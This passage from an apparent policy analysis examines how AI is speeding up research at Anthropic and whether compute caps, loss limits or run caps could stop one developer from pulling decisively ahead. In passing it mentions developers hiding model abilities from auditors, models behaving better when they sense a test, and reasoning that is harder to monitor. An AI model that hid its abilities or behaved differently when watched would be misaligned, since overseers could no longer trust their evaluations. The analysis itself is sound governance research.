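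When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Models still couldn't contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, although employees described early signs of such contributions.

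Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted supporting material, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

The company's own estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

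If overall progress is twice as fast, researchers must have sped up by much more. Training compute also contributes to progress, and its growth didn't accelerate, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than overall progress did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms are improving at two to three times the old pace. If labour and experiments matter equally and research compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra guesses that the increase today is about tenfold, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

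Other evidence points to smaller numbers, though none of it measures quite the same thing:

- In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast. He assumes that better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so his formula turns this into a speedup of only about 1.2.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merge each day. On standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old.
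- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The trial didn't measure how much Opus 4.6 itself helped.

### AI labour or more experiments?

METR's statement about training compute does not rule out that Anthropic increased its research compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it must have. Once AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas worth testing, so each extra chip for experiments yields more progress. This gives the company a strong incentive to buy chips or take them from other uses.

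If AI makes researchers K times as fast and Anthropic expands research compute K-fold in response, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress is K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Dividing the 80% that METR credited to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for the extra experiments.

Tadepalli's explanation requires a less extreme speedup in researchers' work. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute, algorithms would then have to improve 2.2 times as fast. If research compute stayed on its old trend, researchers would have to work 4.2 times as fast to achieve that. If research compute rose in proportion to their speedup, they would only have to work 2.2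 times as fast, which is closer to the cautious estimates above. A company whose AI tools gave the same 2.2-fold speedup, but whose research compute stayed on its old trend, would progress only about 1.4 times as fast overall.

The argument relies heavily on Anthropic's incentives and is weaker evidence of what the company actually did. Anthropic has published its compute allocation for only one point in time, which can't show growth. Its total compute spending has grown rapidly, which loosely fits the argument, but much of the increase may have gone to serving customers and to the high prices of short-term capacity rather than to research.

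Those high prices also weaken the calculation's assumption that Anthropic could add research compute at a constant cost per unit. If each addition costs more than the last, the company buys less and AI's direct help deserves more of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which would be a steep increase even in a tight market.

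Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research. For this delay to raise AI's share to 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe because Anthropic watches its compute so closely, although contracts with customers may leave it less freedom than the formula assumes.

A third possibility is that labour matters much more than the formula allows. If labour's exponent were 0.9, extra compute would explain little. Tadepalli replies that developers spend less on research staff than on research compute, and that a company that divides its budget well should spend on each input in proportion to its exponent. That would put labour's exponent below 0.55. This argument holds if inputs combine as in Greenblatt's formula, but the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu give reason to doubt that they do.

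Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic wanted the extra experiments only because AI had produced more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with the acceleration from those experiments, because AI set it off. But a developer that can't get more chips would get only the acceleration that AI provides without them.

### Choosing better experiments

AI could help such a developer more if it chose experiments well, because the developer would then need to run fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding, using eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting pretraining data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran every experiment on a single H100. Each attempt could use up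 to 40 hours of chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same coding agent and budget. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score, a model that efficient would need about 17. Claude Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

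Models need rapidly shrinking amounts of compute to match expert results, but they are pulling ahead of those results more slowly. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no recent acceleration. The 2.3-fold figure refers to experiments that run one after another. It means finishing in less than half the time on the same hardware, so a company with half the chips might not get the same benefit.

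Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers. Researchers at a frontier developer must also choose which problems to work on, and some of their experiments take weeks. Each attempt in TasteVal used at most about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. If small experiments predict large ones poorly, skill at this scale may save much less compute at the frontier.

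A 2.3-fold saving would offset a 2.3-fold disadvantage in research compute if only the smaller developer had it. But Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so a larger rival can use it too.

### When a lead compounds

If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, a small lead might grow by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, whom Whitfill and Wu quote, has argued that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whether it can depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms with this equation:

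dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(research compute, labour)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together. λ is below 1 if people or AI agents working in parallel duplicate each other's work. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

Suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows in step with A. This feedback loop compounds if each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and fades if each takes longer. The table gives the general conditions for compounding, then, for two values of φ with λ set to 1, the pace after one doubling relative to the pace before it.

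| How labour and compute combine | The loop compounds if | Pace after a doubling, φ = 0.5 | Pace after a doubling, φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | φ > 1 | 0.71× (perfect complements) | 0.62× (perfect complements) |
| Greenblatt's formula | φ + 0.55λ > 1 | 1.04× | 0.90× |
| Substitutes | φ + λ > 1 | Up to 1.41× | Up to 1.23× |

When labour and experiments are complements, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing because there are too few experiments. The loop could then compound only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. With Greenblatt's formula, the outcome depends on a fairly small difference in φ.

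The same conditions apply to two developers that have equal chips and don't copy each other. If better algorithms speed up further progress, the developer that is ahead improves faster and its lead grows, but if they slow it down, the lead shrinks. A leader with more research compute can still stay ahead when the loop fades, though it does so because of its chips rather than the loop.

AI doesn't yet do everything a human researcher does, which can also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that complement one another. It distinguishes efficiency gains, which get more AI research out of each chip, from capability gains, which shrink the set of tasks that only humans can do. Running more copies of a model helps less and less while people still have to do some of the tasks.

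Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before. Unless research compute also grows faster, AI has to make researchers more productive every year just to keep up the present pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

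TasteVal offers some support for a compounding loop. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, and assumed the recent trend would continue. The probability that better research judgement alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it applies results from small, quick experiments to frontier research.

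In November 2026, Anthropic has a lead of a few months, with no clear sign that the lead is self-reinforcing. Once Anthropic releases a model, rivals can also use it in their own research, so only unreleased models give Anthropic help that its rivals lack.

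## Could one developer still pull decisively ahead under a compute cap?

A developer could still pull decisively ahead under a compute cap, but it would need much better methods than its rivals and would have to keep them secret. Such advantages have usually lasted months rather than years. The cap's design also matters, because some versions leave the ratio of compute between developers unchanged, and a general freeze on compute makes an existing lead last longer.

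### What makes a lead decisive

A lead is decisive if the leader can use it to put rivals at a lasting disadvantage before they catch up or offset it, so its length matters only relative to the time the leader needs to do that. A three-month lead would be decisive if the leader could cripple its rivals in two months, but probably harmless if that took two years.

METR's time horizons give some idea of how much capability a lead of a few months represents. The best public models complete 27-hour tasks about half the time, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a rival 6.7 months behind would manage tasks of a little over seven hours, and one 3.3 months behind would manage tasks of about 14 hours.

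Past leads of this size have had no lasting effect. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public got a comparable model, yet OpenAI and Google were still close behind in November. This is weak evidence about future leads, because a more capable model could do more in the same time, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have used the model against its rivals.

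Rivals may also use more compute to offset another developer's better model. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States' real advantage over China is its roughly ninefold lead in AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments, as well as more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military.

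By the same reasoning, a cap on compute shares limits what a leader can do with a better model. If it holds 20% of the world's compute, everyone else holds 80% and can run four times as much AI. To match the others' combined output, the leader would need methods that let its models do the same work with a quarter of the compute. But competing companies may not combine their efforts. Parrack considers a similar objection, that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't.

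### What a cap can limit

A run cap limits the FLOP in any single training run. A share cap limits how much of the world's compute an actor may hold. A research cap limits how much of its own compute a developer may use to improve its models.

The table applies these rules to a leader with 40% of the world's compute and a rival with 10%. Each normally spends 66% of its compute on capabilities, as in Dean and Larsen's example.

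| Rule | Leader's capabilities compute, as share of world total | Rival's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 26.4% | 6.6% | 4 |
| Run cap that both can reach | 26.4% | 6.6% | 4 (but 1 for the largest run) |
| Share cap of 20% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 2 |
| Research cap of 15%, both developers | 6.0% | 1.5% | 4 |
| Research cap of 15%, leader only | 6.0% | 6.6% | 0.9 |

A research cap that applies equally to both developers slows them down but leaves the fourfold gap between them. Either could also raise its allowance by buying more chips. If the same cap applied only to the leader, it would more than erase the leader's advantage.

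The share cap halves the gap only if the leader keeps dividing its compute as before. A leader that raised the share of its chips used for capabilities research from 33% to 66% after the cap would have as much research compute as before. It would serve fewer customers and lose revenue, but it might accept that for a while if it expected a decisive lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. The calculations below assume that everyone obeys the rules.

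### Three worked cases

The lag formula from the first section divides ln(R) by ln(G), where R is the ratio of two developers' effective compute and G is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The table assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year unless a rule freezes it, and that efficiency grows either threefold or, as Ho and colleagues estimated, sixfold a year.

| Situation | Lag if efficiency grows 3× a year | Lag if it grows 6× a year |
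|---|---|---|
| Leader 40%, rival 10% | 6.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Leader cut to 20%, rival 10% | 3.3 months | 2.6 months |
| Equal compute, leader's methods 12 months ahead | 5.3 months | 6.8 months |
| Tenfold compute gap, compute still growing | 11.1 months | 8.7 months |
| Tenfold compute gap, compute frozen | 25.2 months | 15.4 months |
| Twofold compute gap, compute frozen | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |

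A cap that cuts the leader's compute share from 40% to 20% halves the rival's compute-based lag, from 6.7 months to 3.3. The effect isn't immediate, because the leader keeps the models it has already trained. With half the compute, the leader needs 3.3 months of ordinary growth to regain its old effective compute, and the rival catches up by that much in the meantime.

The lag depends largely on who gets the chips the leader would otherwise have had. If they went to the remaining developers in proportion to their existing shares, the rival would rise from 10% to 13.3% and the lag would fall to about two months. If nobody built them, the rival would benefit only from the leader having fewer chips.

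The cap would also slow the leader's research. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute slows algorithmic progress to about 73% of its previous speed. A follower that never copied anything had been falling behind by two and a half months a year because of its smaller research budget, and under the cap it would fall behind by a little over one month a year.

**A secret lead in methods.** Suppose a cap gives two developers equal compute, but one has secret methods that the other will need 12 months to discover. Those methods give the leader three times as much effective compute as its rival if efficiency triples each year, or six times as much if efficiency grows sixfold.

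A year's lead in methods gives only a 5.3- to 6.8-month lead in capability, because the follower's compute keeps growing while it works on its methods. The original fourfold advantage in chips gives about the same lead. A leader whose compute share was halved would need methods 4.6 to 7.6 months ahead of its rival's to make up for the loss.

Under a general freeze, nobody's compute can grow, so a follower can reach the leader's present level only through better methods. If efficiency triples each year, making up a tenfold compute gap takes about 25 months, compared with 11 without the freeze. Even a rule that cut the leader's share of compute from 40% to 20% would leave it 7.6 months ahead if total compute were also frozen, up from 6.7 months before the rule.

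Under a compute cap, the capability gap between the leader's model and the follower's would stay the same size but take longer to close, so the leader would have longer to use its advantage. But more dangerous capabilities would also arrive later for everyone.

Twenty-five months may be too short an estimate, since some methods improve more when training runs grow. With Davidson's invented numbers, the yearly efficiency gain falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold if training compute stays fixed. At that rate, the tenfold gap would last about 30 months. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. Taken literally, that model implies that a complete freeze would stop progress, and a follower could catch up only by copying.

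### How a lead could survive

Developers with equal compute can still produce models of unequal capability. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of six leading developers' models differed by a factor of only 2.4 in mid-2024, so a cap could hardly have brought them much closer. The more a cap equalises compute, the more developers' ranking depends on algorithms, data and talent.

A cap also makes secrets more valuable. A developer that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to stop publishing its methods and to keep its best models for its own use, where rivals can't distil them. According to 机器之心, Anthropic already had an internal model by September 2026 that scored 181.8 on its capabilities index, higher than any Claude model it had released by early December.

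Private data would also give the leader some protection, because a share cap doesn't limit a developer's reinforcement learning environments or its records of how people use its models. If the leader's data made it twice as efficient as a rival with half its compute, its lead would go back up from 3.3 months to 6.7.

The most worrying possibility is that AI-run research compounds a lead. Fixed compute limits this process, but perhaps not enough to prevent a decisive lead. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which labour and compute are mild complements (with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83). Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only about 30-fold.

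A 30-fold limit on the speed-up would hardly reassure a rival, since the leader could make a year's progress in 12 days. However, getting near that limit would take an enormous amount of research labour. If labour and compute are weighted equally, an assumption that reproduces the limit, ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it six times as fast.

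### What would wear the lead down

A share cap restricts the experiments that produce better methods as well as the training runs that use them. How much this hurts the leader depends on whether small experiments are enough to find those methods. Josephson, in *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats that question as a main point of dispute about runaway AI progress. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25. A developer limited to small tests might drop such an idea without learning how much it helps in larger runs.

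Others could also discover the leader's improvements through their own experiments. If the leader holds 20% of the world's compute, everyone else together has four times as much. They don't coordinate, and many do no frontier research, but the leader loses its secret if just one of them finds the same idea and publishes it.

Developers have also found it hard to keep important methods secret, as the rapid spread of reasoning models showed. Departing researchers take what they know with them. A share cap might speed this up, because large research budgets attract good researchers. By Greenblatt's formula, an extra researcher adds about 1.9 times as much progress at a company with four times the research compute, but only about 1.4 times as much at one with twice the compute.

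Reasoning models also show that a developer can keep its lead long after a competitor learns its method, evidently because knowing a method isn't enough to use it well at full scale. As nostalgebraist observes, OpenAI overtook other developers after its progress sped up in 2024, and it dominated the frontier for a time. If Anthropic caught up by adopting the same kind of training later, OpenAI's advantage lasted about a year, even though Anthropic had reportedly reproduced the basic idea within two weeks.

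Even when a method spreads, the leader still benefits from it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given performance, from a performance effect, which raises what each actor can achieve. Cheaper training therefore helps followers reach the leader's old level but does not necessarily bring them closer to its current one. Under a share cap, though, the leader has less extra compute to use with the shared method.

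Copying seems likely to erode an ordinary lead in methods within about a year. According to Epoch AI, no model since GPT-4 has led its index for much longer than three months. But during that period, developers sold their best models soon after finishing them. A leader that used unreleased models for its own research could stay ahead longer, especially if its lead was compounding.

### Capping research compute

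Dean and Larsen propose a research cap to slow the whole field. From January 2027, AI companies would use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research and development. That share would include experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any AI assistance with that work. Companies would log every workload, sort the logs and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results.

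They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI-run research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

A uniform percentage cap does little to stop one developer from dominating, which was never the proposal's purpose. It might even lengthen the leader's advantage, measured in months. Cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 15% of the total is a 4.4-fold reduction, which by Greenblatt's formula would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress. If compute still grew fourfold a year after the initial cut, a fourfold gap in compute would then amount to a lead of about 8.5 months instead of 6.7.

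How developers use their other compute could matter more. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Westover and Sheffield exclude outside access from their definition of capabilities work partly because it spreads power. Once a model is on sale, rivals can use it in their own research, and some will distil it. More customers would also give the leader more data, but if a company trains on a customer conversation, Dean and Larsen count the compute used to produce it as capabilities compute.

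An earlier proposal has the same aim but sets minimums instead of a maximum. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety work whose code and outputs they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They add that slowing American companies would leave Chinese ones less to distil or steal, so a limit on leaders could slow followers too.

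Lifland and colleagues offer another option that addresses compounding more directly, which is to let companies use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. A leader could not then use its newest internal model to build the next one. If it already sold access to its older models, rivals could use the same models for research as the leader.

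elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate research caps as about as good as such delays, or slightly better. Political difficulties aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows progress at once and the delay has longer-term benefits. A combination also makes sense for preventing dominance, since a uniform research cap doesn't remove the advantage of a better unreleased model.

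All of these limits leave companies with reserves they could use if they broke the agreement. A company that went from using 15% of its compute for capabilities back to 66% would have 4.4 times as much compute for that work, without buying more chips. If it put the extra compute into training while its rivals kept to the cap, it would gain about seven months on them. The rivals could do the same, but only after they noticed.

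### Publishing the algorithms

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for international control of AI development that Lifland and colleagues helped write, would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances rather than keep them secret. This would remove most of the 12-month lead in the second worked case. Followers would still need time to train a model with each new method, and private data could still give a developer an advantage.

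Publication is risky because anyone with unmonitored chips can use the methods too. backslashN explains that the plan treats it as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the published algorithms. The less compute training needs, the harder that assumption is to defend. Another commenter in the same thread concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

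At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s, or about 0.05% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, would take roughly nine or ten months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If published methods became three times as efficient over a year, the same chips could then produce an equally capable model in just over three months. Openness would therefore keep known developers close together, but it would also make it easier for a hidden developer to catch up with them.

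### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Pachocki proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. A limit on loss constrains the result of pretraining rather than the chips used for it, so a developer with better methods reaches the limit sooner but can't go past it. Followers could then catch up with the leader's pretraining, which they couldn't do under a uniform research cap.

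This is an advantage if better methods are the main source of leads. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who calls loss "directionally much better than just compute" as a basis for slowing development, because much of the acceleration appears to come from efficiency. 机器之心 lists further reasons in OpenAI's favour: loss summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a maximum score the way benchmarks do, and can be measured before potentially risky reinforcement learning starts.

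Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

Developers could also easily make their loss look worse. They might change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train for something other than predicting the next token. Neither change has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on a capabilities index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about how good it is.

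*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could still be very capable, but its measured loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but detecting subtler ones would require reading training code and data, and perhaps training a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

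Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with very intensive reinforcement learning. Mistakes in how that training rewards a model can make it behave badly. Results from four recent Claude models partly support this concern. In Anthropic's automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. On the other side, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

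The shift to reinforcement learning matters for dominance because rivals can't see one another's training environments. A developer that reached the limit first could keep improving its model with private tasks and data while followers caught up in pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models might already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. If so, the leader could gain a decisive advantage without crossing the limit.

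They also warn that developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use. Someone could steal these methods, or the leader could apply them all at once if it broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, which they expect to slow development, but would prefer that it also restricted algorithmic progress.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. 机器之心 reports that outside evaluators would have access to unreleased models, and that developers would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and benefits from reinforcement learning, so it has an interest in how such limits work. But both companies' own scores support Kaplan's point that loss alone misses a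 lot.

### A cap on single training runs

Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a cap on single training runs at that level would not have restricted most of them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, according to 机器之心. The laws use it as a threshold for safety duties, not as a limit on training. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

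A cap on the size of training runs also does little to limit research. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had enough chips to complete about 146 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year if it had used them for nothing else. A developer with a tenth as many chips could have completed about 15. Both could train a model at the cap, but the larger developer could test ten times as many training recipes first. If a developer can stay at the frontier with runs below the cap, as Kaplan thinks possible, who leads depends on research compute and methods.

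The figure is also somewhat encouraging for followers. A smaller developer has the resources for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the final run doesn't prevent it from competing. Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with a much smaller run.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, cautions against reading too much into Anthropic's statement, since the company's strongest models may be exceptions. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP today, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model, whose pretraining the company has delayed by at least six weeks, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

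If that guess is right, a cap of 10^26 would cut the compute Anthropic could use fifteenfold. Making up for that through better methods would take about two and a half years if efficiency tripled each year. The cap would hold back the largest developers and let others catch up in scale. However, Nesov's numbers are guesses based on prices and hardware, and only Anthropic knows how much compute its best models used.

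A run cap also needs a rule for models that developers train in stages. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic often continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting again. If each stage counted as a separate run, a developer could train one model with many times the capped amount of compute and still comply.

### When a cap is enough

A leader that needs more time to use its lead must have a larger secret advantage in methods. The table combines compute and methods in the lag formula to estimate how far ahead the leader's methods would have to be, with compute growing fourfold and efficiency threefold a year. The results are original estimates and assume that the rival doesn't copy the leader's methods.

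| Time the leader needs | 4× the rival's compute | 2× the rival's compute | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | No lead in methods needed | No lead in methods needed | 6.8 months |
| 6 months | No lead in methods needed | 6 months | 13.6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 19.6 months | 27.1 months |

If a developer needs a year to turn a lead into a decisive advantage, a cap on compute share that halves the leader's advantage gives substantial protection. The leader would need methods almost 20 months ahead of its rival's, which is longer than OpenAI's advantage from reasoning seems to have lasted. If a developer needs only three months, the same cap fails even when both developers use identical methods. Only near-equal compute would then help, and a developer could still overcome that with methods less than seven months ahead of its rival's.

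A cap is therefore most likely to prevent a decisive lead when it leaves rivals with similar amounts of compute for research, total compute keeps growing, and methods spread within a few months. Rivals also need access to models about as good as those the leader uses for its own research. Limiting chips can't ensure the last two conditions, but publishing algorithms or delaying the internal use of new models would help.

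A cap is likely to fail if it covers only single training runs, or if it cuts everyone's compute by the same percentage, which preserves the leader's advantage. Even with equal compute, it could fail if one developer's unreleased models made its research several times as fast as its rivals'. At three times the normal pace of algorithmic progress, for example, that developer would build a 12-month lead in methods in six months.
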